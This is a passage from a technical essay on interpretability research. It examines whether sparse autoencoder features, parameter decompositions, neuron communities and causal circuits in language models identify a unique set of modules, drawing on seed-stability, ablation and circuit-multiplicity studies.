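Later layers can recover $a$ as $(h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2$ and $b$ as $(h_2-h_1)/\sqrt2$. If a researcher sets $h_1$ to zero, both formulas give $(a+b)/2$, which damages both tasks. Setting $h_2$ to zero also damages both.

Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives new units, $z_A = (h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2$ and $z_B = (h_2-h_1)/\sqrt2$. Setting $z_A$ to zero removes $a$ and leaves $b$ intact, and setting $z_B$ to zero does the reverse. The network is the same as before, but in these coordinates it has two separate functions.

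A graph of the original neurons would be misleading here. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and have equal variance, the covariance of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is zero. The neurons would then look like two unrelated modules, although each carries half of both tasks.

Rotating the axes does not always separate the functions. If $h_1 = a+b$ and $h_2 = b$, then $a$ changes the activations along the direction (1, 0) and $b$ changes them along (1, 1). These directions are 45 degrees apart, so rotated axes, which stay at right angles, can't line up with both. The linear map $z_A = h_1 - h_2$, $z_B = h_2$ separates the functions because linear maps can shear the space as well as rotate it.

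### Unit-level, orthogonal and linear modularity

Saha and colleagues turned this idea into three nested definitions of modularity. They look for a matrix $M$ that converts a layer's activations $h$ into new coordinates $z = Mh$, which they split into a block $z_A$ for one function, a block $z_B$ for another and a remainder. In unit-level modularity $M$ may only reorder the neurons, in orthogonal modularity it may rotate the space, and in linear modularity it may be any invertible matrix that does not stretch some directions far more than others.

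In recurrent networks, which process an input step by step, they trained $M$ so that a simple readout could perform task A from $z_A$ alone and task B from $z_B$ alone. They then ran the network with one block set to zero at every step and measured its accuracy on both tasks. Their double-dissociation index is

$$\text{DDI} = \max\bigl(\min(\Delta_A, \Delta_B) - \max(\Delta'_A, \Delta'_B),\; 0\bigr)$$

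where $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ are the drops in accuracy on each task when its own block is missing, and $\Delta'_A$ and $\Delta'_B$ are the drops when the other task's block is missing. The index is positive only if the smaller intended drop exceeds the larger unintended one.

The main test used networks of 256 neurons that had learned 11 tasks. One task is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another is to report the stronger of two stimuli. Saha and colleagues chose this pair because the tasks share no computation. Some networks used the activation function softplus, which never gives a negative output, and others used tanh, which keeps outputs between −1 and 1.

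| Units | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Individual neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Random guessing would be right about 20% of the time, and the intact networks are right more than 95% of the time, so an index of about 0.75 would mean that each ablation reduced accuracy on its own task to chance and left the other task unharmed. The softplus networks come close to 0.75 after a rotation. In the tanh networks, sorting the neurons by how much their activity varied in each task gave an index of zero, and searching for a better sorting raised it only to 0.08.

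Every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear map can't be worse than the best rotation. The softplus score still falls from 0.73 for rotations to 0.70 for linear maps, which must be due to an imperfect search or noise in the test.

In a second experiment, tanh networks classified either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. Sorting or rotating the neurons did not separate the two tasks, but a more general linear map did. Ablating the motion block cut accuracy on motion from 87% to 51%, near chance, but accuracy on colour fell only to 84%. Ablating the colour block mainly reduced accuracy on colour. Whether a network looks modular can therefore depend on the choice of units.

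The evidence from larger models is less direct. In the image model Swin-Base, linear maps separated a picture's content from its artistic style far better than any grouping of neurons did. But the test checked whether similar images were close together in each block and did not involve ablation.

### Could the map create the modules?

Saha and colleagues ran several controls to test whether a flexible map could separate any two functions. They tried pairs of tasks that share computations, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. The index for these pairs never exceeded 0.052, even at the most favourable settings.

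For the motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.261. Maps that stretched the space by the same amounts but in random directions averaged 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010. In the image model, training on random content and style labels also gave results near chance.

These controls are good evidence that the separation was already present in the networks. They don't show that the networks have one set of modules, because the researchers chose the two functions in advance and trained the map to separate them. Eleven tasks make 55 pairs, each with its own map, and the blocks for one pair need not be compatible with those for another. Saha and colleagues leave open whether the approach extends to more than two functions.

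A split between two functions also leaves out a large remainder. In the motion and colour networks, ablating this remainder lowered accuracy on both tasks to about 72%, so it contained information that both tasks used. The researcher must also choose the size of the blocks. The index stopped rising once each block had 15 to 20 dimensions, and blocks of 50 dimensions did about as well.

### Choosing units without choosing functions

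Researchers who don't know a network's functions in advance need some other way to pick a basis. Correlations between activations aren't always enough. In the two-neuron example, if $a$ and $b$ are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the activations look statistically identical after any rotation. Researchers then need additional assumptions, or evidence about how later layers use the activations, to choose one set of axes.

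*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes some assumptions that make the decomposition of activations into features unique. Independent component analysis can recover the original signals if they are statistically independent and not normally distributed, and if there are no more of them than activation dimensions. Non-negative matrix factorisation has a unique solution if no values are negative and each feature has at least one example in which almost no other feature is active. Activations in neural networks often violate these conditions. The survey lists "identifiability issues" among the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders, which assume only that features are sparse and combine linearly.

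### How sparse autoencoder features change with the seed

Sparse autoencoders can find different features in the same activations. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 of them on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. All 96 received the same data in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting values.

Gerasimov and colleagues counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. The two directions can therefore be up to about 45 degrees apart. This threshold is still far above chance, since the closest of 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.14. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the same threshold but adds a stricter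 count, in which a feature's encoder and decoder directions must both match those of the same feature in the other run.

On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, while 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%. With more training, the unstable share fell at first but levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens of text.

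These shares depend heavily on the setting. The unstable share was 0.5% in a late layer of Gemma-2-2B, 22% in an early layer of GPT-2 and 47% in a middle layer of Pythia-160M when the dictionary had 65,536 features. It also depends on the type of autoencoder. The original design, which penalises the sum of the feature activations, had almost no unstable features in GPT-2, but it reconstructed the model's activations less accurately than the main design, which keeps only the 64 largest feature activations.

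Removing unstable features had much less effect on both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their being active less often. Automatic descriptions of unstable features often concerned fragments of words. The term "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of those for stable features.

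A plausible description does not show that a feature is reproducible. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but some still received high interpretability scores. This matters for groups of features too, because researchers often justify a module by saying that its features make sense together.

### Unstable features in a stable subspace

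Gerasimov and colleagues then asked whether the unstable features were noise or different descriptions of the same thing. They computed the main directions spanned by the unstable features of one run and measured how much of a second run's unstable features lay along them. These directions described the second run's unstable features almost as well as the second run's own main directions did.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the real structure fills three dimensions, and one run finds three features along the axes. Another run finds the features

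$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1), \qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2), \qquad \tfrac13(2,-1,2)$$

The three features from the second run are also at right angles to one another and span the same space. But each has a cosine similarity of at most 2/3 with any feature from the first run, which is just below the threshold, so no feature in one run matches a feature in the other.

An experiment with artificial data reproduced the effect. It used 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them confined to a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly on every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

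How far this explains real features is less certain. GPT-2's unstable features have an effective rank of roughly 450 to 500, meaning that they spread over about that many of the 768 available dimensions. A random 450-dimensional subspace would capture about 59% of the variance of a typical set of directions, so some agreement between runs is expected by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues present shared subspaces as one mechanism behind instability and don't claim that it accounts for every unstable feature.

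They also built more stable dictionaries by pooling features from several runs, removing near-duplicates and keeping the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed the activations about as well as ordinary ones. Such a pool would give a graph more reproducible nodes, but stability across seeds would not be enough to make them canonical, because Leask and colleagues had found that the features also change with the size of the dictionary.

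### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition divides up a network's weights, not its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, approximate each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of rank-one subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent measures how strongly the incoming activations point along one direction, $V_c$, and outputs a proportional amount along another, $U_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns.

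The sum alone does not determine the subcomponents. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ hold the vectors, then $UV^\top = (UR)(R^{-1}V^\top)$ for any invertible matrix $R$, so different sets of subcomponents can give the same weights. Choosing among these sets requires other criteria.

An earlier version of the method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (2025)*, required the subcomponents to add up to the original weights, to be simple, and to be few on any given input. Bushnaq and colleagues strengthened the test of which subcomponents an input needs. A second network predicts which subcomponents are causally important at each position in a text. Removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, should not change the output. Training searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most and penalises the decomposition for those changes.

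When applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the method produced 9,972 subcomponents in active use. On average, 205 of them were important at any one position.

### Grouping subcomponents into components

A mechanism may involve several weight matrices, so Bushnaq and colleagues also group subcomponents into larger components. This is a partition problem, but their score is a description length instead of modularity:

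$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,\bigl(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\bigr)$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of positions at which any member of group $i$ is important, and $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in the group. The first term is the information needed to identify an active group among the $k$ groups. The second is the information needed to describe the group's contents, which a reader has to inspect whenever the group is active, even if only one member matters. Merging subcomponents that usually work together reduces the first term by more than it increases the second.

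The free parameter $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two costs, much as $\gamma$ does for modularity. Suppose two subcomponents are important equally often, and when one is important the other is too with probability $p$. Merging them lowers the total if

$$\alpha < \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}$$

With 10,000 groups, they merge when $p$ is above 13% for $\alpha = 1$, 60% for $\alpha = 10$ and 94% for $\alpha = 100$. Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune $\alpha$ carefully, partly because individual subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret, and they rarely used the groups in their analyses.

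This rule of thumb ignores a small saving that behaves like the resolution limit. Every merger shortens the list of groups by one, which makes every active group slightly cheaper to name. Two subcomponents that never work together should therefore still merge if

$$\alpha\,(s_1+s_2) < 1.44\,\bar{s}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average of $s_i$ over all groups. In the decomposed model, the average subcomponent is important at about 2% of positions. With $\alpha = 1$, two unrelated subcomponents would merge if they were important at less than about 3% of positions between them. With $\alpha = 10$, the limit would be 0.3%. For very rare subcomponents, the saving is almost the same whichever partner they get, so many different groupings should have nearly equal costs.

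The search is also random. It starts with every subcomponent alone and ranks all mergers by cost. It then picks one at random, usually from near the top of the ranking, to avoid getting stuck in a poor solution. At the setting Bushnaq and colleagues used, the lowest-cost merger has an 18% chance of being picked at each step, and the top five together have a 63% chance. Different runs might make the same mergers in a different order and reach the same result, but when several mergers have almost the same cost, the choice between them is largely random.

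### Agreement across seeds

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with five random seeds. For each vector in one run, they found the vector in another run with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities. They did the same for transcoders, which replace part of a network with a wider layer of sparse features. Some transcoders were trained locally, to reproduce each layer's activations, and others end to end, to reproduce the model's final output.

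| What they compared | Similarity across seeds | Similarity at initialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Output vectors $U$ of subcomponents | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Input vectors $V$ of subcomponents | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Subcomponents as whole matrices | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Whole components (groups of subcomponents) | 0.32 | Not given |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained locally | 0.81 | Not given |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained locally | 0.61 | Not given |
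| Per-layer transcoders, trained end to end | 0.44 | Not given |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained end to end | 0.35 | Not given |

The agreement between subcomponents is well above its starting level but far from complete. The figure for whole matrices understates this agreement, because the cosine similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their $U$ and $V$ vectors. If the $U$ vectors and the $V$ vectors each have a similarity of 0.5, the matrices have a similarity of only 0.25.

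The training goal seems to matter more than whether a method splits weights or activations. Agreement for per-layer transcoders falls from 0.81 to 0.44 when they are trained to reproduce the output instead of the activations. Reproducing every activation probably leaves less freedom, but Bushnaq and colleagues point out that some activations are irrelevant to what the model does, so part of the higher agreement could be about irrelevant details.

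They suggest that a network may have "an entire space of optimal parameter components", all faithful to how it computes, rather than a single correct decomposition. Their results are compatible with this but don't establish it, because low similarity would also occur if the training often stopped short of the best solution. Distinguishing these explanations would require checking whether the dissimilar decompositions are equally faithful.

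The decomposition Bushnaq and colleagues analysed in detail is only partly faithful. When they searched for the most damaging ablations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents, the divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. They don't think complete robustness is desirable, since an adversary can exploit faint interference that hardly ever matters, but they expect much more robustness to be achievable. Better training might therefore change how much the seeds agree.

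They also argue that faithfulness is probably closer to what researchers want than agreement across seeds is. They are right that agreement is not enough, because using single neurons as the units gives perfect agreement even in a network whose functions are spread over many neurons. If the aim is to edit a model or predict the effect of an ablation, any faithful decomposition is enough. But a claim to have found *the* modules of a network also requires showing that the decomposition is unique, and faithfulness can't show this if many different decompositions are equally faithful.

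Splitting and seed dependence are also separate problems, because a method whose units rarely split when the dictionary grows can still find different units with a new seed. In a per-layer transcoder with about 4,000 features, 57% of the features had more than one match in a version with about 32,000, which suggests that the larger version had split them. For parameter decomposition, the figure was 2.7%.

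### Narrower targets

Decompositions seem to agree better when they target a smaller part of the model. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decomposed only the parts of the same four-layer model that process the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", and put everything else into one catch-all component per matrix. Two runs with different seeds agreed strongly, especially on the input vectors, whereas agreement between decompositions of the full model had been only about 0.5.

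They also decomposed the model for each prompt separately. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition, 69 had a strong match in at least one of the separate decompositions. Of these, 18 had a match only in the numpy decomposition, 19 only in the pandas one, and 32 in both. This is roughly what one would expect if the method were finding real parts of the network.

The test is easy, though, because there were few directions on which the runs could differ. Two short prompts produce only a handful of different activations, and 77 subcomponents over 24 matrices is about three per matrix. Vigouroux and Sharkey also warn that networks sometimes perform a task by several redundant mechanisms, in which case the method could recover some and leave the rest in the catch-all. The units also depend on a question the researchers picked, as with the task pairs Saha and colleagues chose.

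### What a partition inherits from its units

If learned features are unstable, any partition of them is unstable too. When a researcher trains a new autoencoder and builds a new graph, some of the old features don't reappear, and an edge can have a counterpart only if both of its features do. In the main experiment, the average rate of reappearance for GPT-2 was 75%, so if features reappeared independently, only about 0.75² ≈ 56% of edges would have a counterpart in the new graph. The true share could be higher, because stable features are active more often and are more likely to resemble features in the next layer. Even much smaller changes to the graph could change the ranking of partitions with nearly equal modularity.

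Rerunning Louvain or Leiden, or changing the edge weights, can't reveal this problem because the nodes stay the same. Testing the units requires training new autoencoders and repeating the whole analysis.

To measure the distance between the resulting partitions with variation of information, researchers would have to restrict the comparison to features that match across runs. In GPT-2, this would keep the features that account for most of the model's computation, but it would leave out the rest and so miss any module made mostly of unstable features.

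Researchers could partly avoid this problem by comparing the subspaces that modules span in each layer, instead of matching individual features. In the three-dimensional example, no feature from one run matches any from the other, but if each run puts its three features in one module, the two modules span the same space. With this comparison, unstable features would be harmless as long as the mixing stayed inside a module.

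The comparison is informative only if the modules are small, because a module with enough features in a layer can span all of that layer's dimensions. If Balcells and colleagues' partition of GPT-2's features has about 1,200 groups, the average group has around 20 features per layer. Two random 20-dimensional subspaces in GPT-2 would share about 3% of their variance, so a large overlap between runs would be strong evidence that both runs produced the same module.

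This approach fails if the clustering divides a shared subspace between several modules, because a different choice of features could then move the boundaries between them. It also can't determine how to divide a subspace into features, so it could support a claim about a module but not about its individual features. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the subspace of all the unstable features together, which is far larger than any one module is likely to be. Whether the subspaces of individual modules also reappear across seeds is still unknown.

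## Whether causal tests single out one set of modules

Many partitions of a network can have nearly the same modularity score, and varying the edge weights or the units produces more partitions. Researchers use the score only as a stand-in for function, so ablating each group and seeing what the network loses might identify the right partition when the score can't. Shilov and colleagues found neuron groups in Llama-3.1-8B and checked thousands of groups by ablation, which makes their results a good test of this idea.

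### From ten million prompts to a graph

For each of ten million prompts, Shilov and colleagues estimated how much every neuron contributed to the model's top prediction for the next word. If $h$ is a neuron's activation at the end of the prompt and $\hat y$ is the top prediction, the neuron's attribution score is

$$a = \left|\,h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial h}\right|$$

This score approximates how much the log-probability of the prediction would change if the activation fell to zero. They listed the five highest-scoring of the 14,336 neurons in each layer.

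An edge connects two neurons that often make the list together. Its weight is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the count of prompts they share exceeds the count expected by chance. For example, two neurons that each make the list on 10,000 of the ten million prompts would share about 10 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. If they share 111, the edge weight is about 32. The graph includes only edges with a weight of at least 8 and a count of at least 5.

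### The Constant Potts Model

The study searched for groups with Leiden, but the score was not modularity. It was the Constant Potts Model, which Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, proposed as a way around the resolution limit. Up to a constant, the score is

$$\sum_{c}\left[\,e_c - \gamma\,\frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{2}\right]$$

where $e_c$ is the total edge weight inside group $c$ and $n_c$ is its number of nodes. Every pair of nodes in a group costs $\gamma$, whether or not an edge joins them. Merging groups $r$ and $s$ changes the score by

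$$e_{rs} - \gamma\,n_r n_s$$

so a merger pays only if the average weight between a node in one group and a node in the other is above $\gamma$, counting missing edges as zero. *Significant Scales in Community Structure* (2013) describes $\gamma$ as the desired density of the groups. In the neuron graph, where the weights are z-scores, $\gamma$ is a threshold on the average z-score. For two neurons that each make the list on 10,000 prompts, a $\gamma$ of 32 means coinciding on more than about 111 prompts, and a $\gamma$ of 1,024 means coinciding on more than about 3,250.

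Unlike modularity's merge formula, this one doesn't depend on the size of the whole graph. In the ring of 24 five-node cliques, merging two neighbours changes the score by $1 - 25\gamma$, so the cliques stay separate for any $\gamma$ between 0.04 and 1, however long the ring is. Near-ties are also less of a problem. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the partition with one clique per group scores 120, and merging two neighbours lowers this by 11.5, or nearly 10%. The alternatives with the closest scores remove a single node from its clique, which lowers the score by 2, and they hardly differ from the best partition.

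Traag and colleagues call a score resolution-limit-free if any set of groups from a graph's best partition is also the best partition of that part of the graph on its own. They proved that the Constant Potts Model has this property, but they point out that the best partition may not be unique. Each group's contribution to the score depends on that group alone, so if part of the graph has two equally good divisions, either can appear in a best partition. Ten separate parts with a two-way tie in each would give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ best partitions, which would differ only within those ten parts.

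*Quality, Stability, and Selection* (2026) looked for a value of $\gamma$ at which a graph's known groups score at least as well as alternatives that merge or split them. In the harder version of the test, such a value existed for 74 of 90 artificial graphs with built-in groups, but for none of ten real graphs from DBLP, a database of computer science publications.

Shilov and colleagues ran Leiden at six values of $\gamma$, doubling from 32 to 1,024. They removed 17 "always on" neurons, which appeared on the list for more than 20% of prompts, discarded groups of more than 128 neurons, and called the remaining groups communities.

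### Three ablation tests

The tests used another ten million prompts. Each test measures the KL divergence between the model's original prediction and its prediction after an ablation, which is zero if the two are identical. The study uses 0.7 as its threshold for a large change, which is about the divergence when the model was certain of a word and the ablation cuts that word's probability to 50%. Its threshold for a small change is 0.2, which is about the divergence when the probability falls only to 82%.

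A community explains a prompt within a set of layers if it passes three tests. The necessity test ablates the community's neurons in those layers, which must change the prediction by at least 0.7. The sufficiency test keeps the community and the always-on neurons and ablates every other neuron in those layers, which must change the prediction by no more than 0.2. The layer-necessity test ablates every neuron in those layers except the always-on ones, which must change the prediction by at least 0.7. Without this last test, a community could pass the sufficiency test in layers that hardly affect the prediction for that prompt.

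The attention heads and all other layers stay active throughout the test. A community that passes therefore accounts only for what certain layers contribute to the prediction.

| Communities counted | Layers a community must explain | Held-out prompts explained |
|---|---|---|
| All six resolutions | At least 1 | 10.3% |
| All six resolutions | At least 4 | 8.7% |
| All six resolutions | At least 12 | 3.3% |
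| Best single resolution (256) | At least 1 | 5.7% |
| Best pair of resolutions (128 and 512) | At least 1 | 8.1% |
| All six, with at most 16 neurons per community | At least 1 | 6.7% |

Shilov and colleagues repeated the analysis with one million prompts and, as a baseline, shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, so that every community kept its size and its layers but had arbitrary members. The first 10,000 shuffled communities explained 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the same number of real ones. The result also depended on how the researchers chose neurons. When they ranked neurons by activation alone, the communities explained less than 3% of prompts, about the same as the shuffled ones.

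The real communities do clearly better than arbitrary groups, but 2.9% is high for arbitrary groups. This may be partly because one neuron sometimes makes most of a layer's contribution, so any community containing that neuron could pass in that layer, whatever its other members are. Passing in one layer is therefore weak evidence for grouping neurons from different layers. The 8.7% figure is better evidence because it requires one community to pass in at least four layers.

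### What the tests choose between

Communities from several partitions pass the causal tests, and because some of these communities overlap, no single partition contains them all. The best single resolution explains only a little over half of the prompts that the others do, though it should explain nearly all of them if the tests singled out one partition. The best pair of resolutions doesn't include that resolution.

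Shilov and colleagues say that dividing neurons into disjoint groups may not reflect how the model is organised, because a neuron may take part in several mechanisms.

They found that the communities were sensitive to both the resolution and the text used to build the graph. They don't report how well Leiden runs with different random seeds agree. Traag and colleagues proved that applying Leiden repeatedly leads to a partition in which every subset of every group is locally optimally assigned, but many partitions can meet that condition. Another seed might give the same communities or different ones that explain just as many prompts.

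A researcher could use the share of prompts explained to choose between seeds, but only with a limit on group size. Without one, a single group containing every neuron would pass all three tests wherever the layers matter, because ablating it would ruin the prediction and keeping it would change nothing. Modularity avoids this outcome by subtracting the within-group edge weight expected from the neurons' degrees. The causal tests rely instead on a cap of 128 neurons, which Shilov and colleagues call arbitrary. A different cap could favour a different partition.

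### Six neurons that follow "an"

The six neurons whose ablation made the model put "crucial" after "an" belong to a community that promotes words beginning with a vowel. They lie in six layers between layer 2 and layer 14. On 8,000 randomly chosen prompts ending in "an", ablating these six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. When only these six and four always-on neurons were kept, out of the 86,016 in those layers, the median divergence was 0.053. Of the prompts that the full community explains, 99.7% end in "an". Together, these results make a very strong case that this group is functional.

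Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 subsets of the six on 100 prompts, ablating the other neurons in those layers except the always-on ones.

| Neurons kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 alone | 0.68 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

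No single neuron is necessary. The layer-14 neuron has the strongest effect alone, but the group works just as well without it. The neurons in layers 5 and 12 together recover most of the behaviour. The layer-14 neuron and almost any other neuron in the group also recover most of it, so two pairs with no neuron in common can each do this. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting".

The tests also leave the group's boundary uncertain. Keeping the three neurons in layers 5, 12 and 14 would almost certainly give a divergence well below 0.2, since keeping just two of them gives 0.07. Removing all three gives 2.20, well above 0.7. These figures are averages from a partly ablated model, and other neurons might compensate in the intact one, but the figures suggest that a group of three would pass about as easily as the group of six.

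Other communities are less redundant. In one community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raises the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so any group that performs this function has to include that neuron.

### How often separate subsets do the same job

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for this kind of redundancy in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz gave the models two-step questions, such as one asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with values from a prompt that asked only for the first step, the country. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer ("France" in this example) above the correct one ("Paris"). Overwriting 12 random neurons never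 had this effect.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each set of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the answer. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only weakly preferred the correct answer, but in 4 of the other 13. The link with the model's confidence is tentative, because Yavuz chose the cut-off for a weak preference after seeing one model's results.

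The result of a causal test can also depend on the type of intervention. In a separate experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a smaller model answered questions about capital cities, and the model's preference for the correct answer fell by 27%. Replacing the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on these neurons, but there was no sign that they carried information about the particular city.

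Shilov and colleagues ablated neurons only by setting them to zero, so their tests can't distinguish a community that computes something different for each prompt it explains from one that supplies the same signal every time. Excluding the always-on neurons removes only the most obvious constant signals.

### Counting every explanation in very small networks

In a large model, researchers can test only a tiny fraction of the possible groups. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

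They tried two strategies. In the first, they looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the neurons and connections, that compute XOR correctly with everything else removed. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 explanations in total.

The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for the neurons that carry out each step. To test a possible match between steps and neurons, the researchers copy those neurons' activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They considered only two algorithms, but found that 159 ways of matching steps to neurons passed every test.

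As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% did under the second. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

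The criterion for counting circuits is loose. Any circuit that works in isolation counts, so adding an idle connection to a working circuit yields another circuit. Circuits also didn't have to be necessary to be counted. The copying test is stricter, so its 159 matches are more troubling than the 85 circuits.

These networks also have more capacity than XOR needs. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model learns far more than four tasks, so the counts don't apply directly to one. The researchers accept that the problem might disappear in larger models, but argue that anyone who thinks so has to show why.

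*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect that causal tests won't single out one set of modules. The number of possible circuits grows combinatorially with a model's depth and width, so many different circuits must produce nearly the same final vector. If the correct answer leads by a clear margin, these small differences don't change the prediction. The paper proves that several circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to the same behaviour. The argument is similar to the one for near-ties in modularity.

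### How far reasonable choices change a circuit

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured the problem for one task in GPT-2 small. The model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary". Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, including how to rank connections, how to ablate them and how to measure success. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits had only 4% of their connections in common.

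Mahale's program turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers it mainly used and how large it was. These statements differed for 73% of pairs. The most common statement, from 41% of the combinations, placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common, from 28%, in the late layers.

Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of the same size, statements differed for 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits matched in size. The methods therefore find more than noise, but two competent analysts could still easily disagree. All circuits with 5,000 or more edges gave the same statement, but at each smaller size, 34% to 58% of pairs differed. The lower disagreement relative to random circuits came entirely from circuits with 200 edges or fewer.

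Changing the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, had almost no effect. Holding the seed fixed lowered the overall disagreement by 0.1 percentage points, while holding the measure of success fixed lowered it by 14 points. An analyst who only reran the method with new seeds would have missed nearly all of the disagreement.

The choice of units also matters here. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured how consistently circuits in Gemma-2-2B reuse the same units. Circuits made of whole components scored between 91% and 100% on every task. Circuits made of learned features scored between 2% and 5% on three tasks, and 22% and 29% on two others.

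### When different circuits do the same thing

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that two circuits can look different and still be the same mechanism. Their main task was copying. The model receives a sequence of random words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to predict the next word. The researchers varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a control that mixed them. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), or 75 circuits in total.

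Depending on the model, circuits from different bands shared an average of 37% to 76% of their edges. Repeated extractions from the same band differed almost as much, so the differences between bands are weak evidence that the models copy rare and common words in different ways. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits also improved accuracy on the other bands, by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In all but the smallest model, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

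The transfer test can detect separate mechanisms, at least in networks built to have them. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to answer either by copying from the prompt or by recalling a memorised pair, depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two methods relied on different components. The circuits for the two methods shared only 21% of their edges, and the edges specific to one method did not help with the other.

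Mahale rejects the idea that the GPT-2 circuits are one mechanism in different forms, because the circuits agreed on which examples they got right barely more often than chance would predict. This is weak evidence for different mechanisms. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and accuracy across the range of sizes ran from 51%, about what guessing between two names would give, to 95%. Circuits that barely work are little evidence of how the model does the task, and circuits with 95% accuracy could disagree only about a few errors.

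The two studies are compatible. Mahale varied the method and kept many poor circuits. Makou and colleagues used one method, and every copying circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy, except in the smallest model. Their results support the view that a single mechanism can have many descriptions, but leave open whether a model also has several independent routes to the same answer. They say that testing this would require ablating multiple circuits together.

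### From circuits to partitions

A circuit for one behaviour leaves out most of the network, and circuits for two behaviours can overlap. A partition must assign every unit to exactly one module, including units whose function nobody has studied.

A behaviour can therefore have many circuits even if the network has only one good partition. All the small subsets that preserve the "an" behaviour lie inside the same group of six neurons, so a partition that keeps the six together is equally right whichever subset a circuit study finds. Multiple circuits are a problem for the idea of a single good partition when they cross group boundaries, as they would if a model had two independent routes to the same answer.

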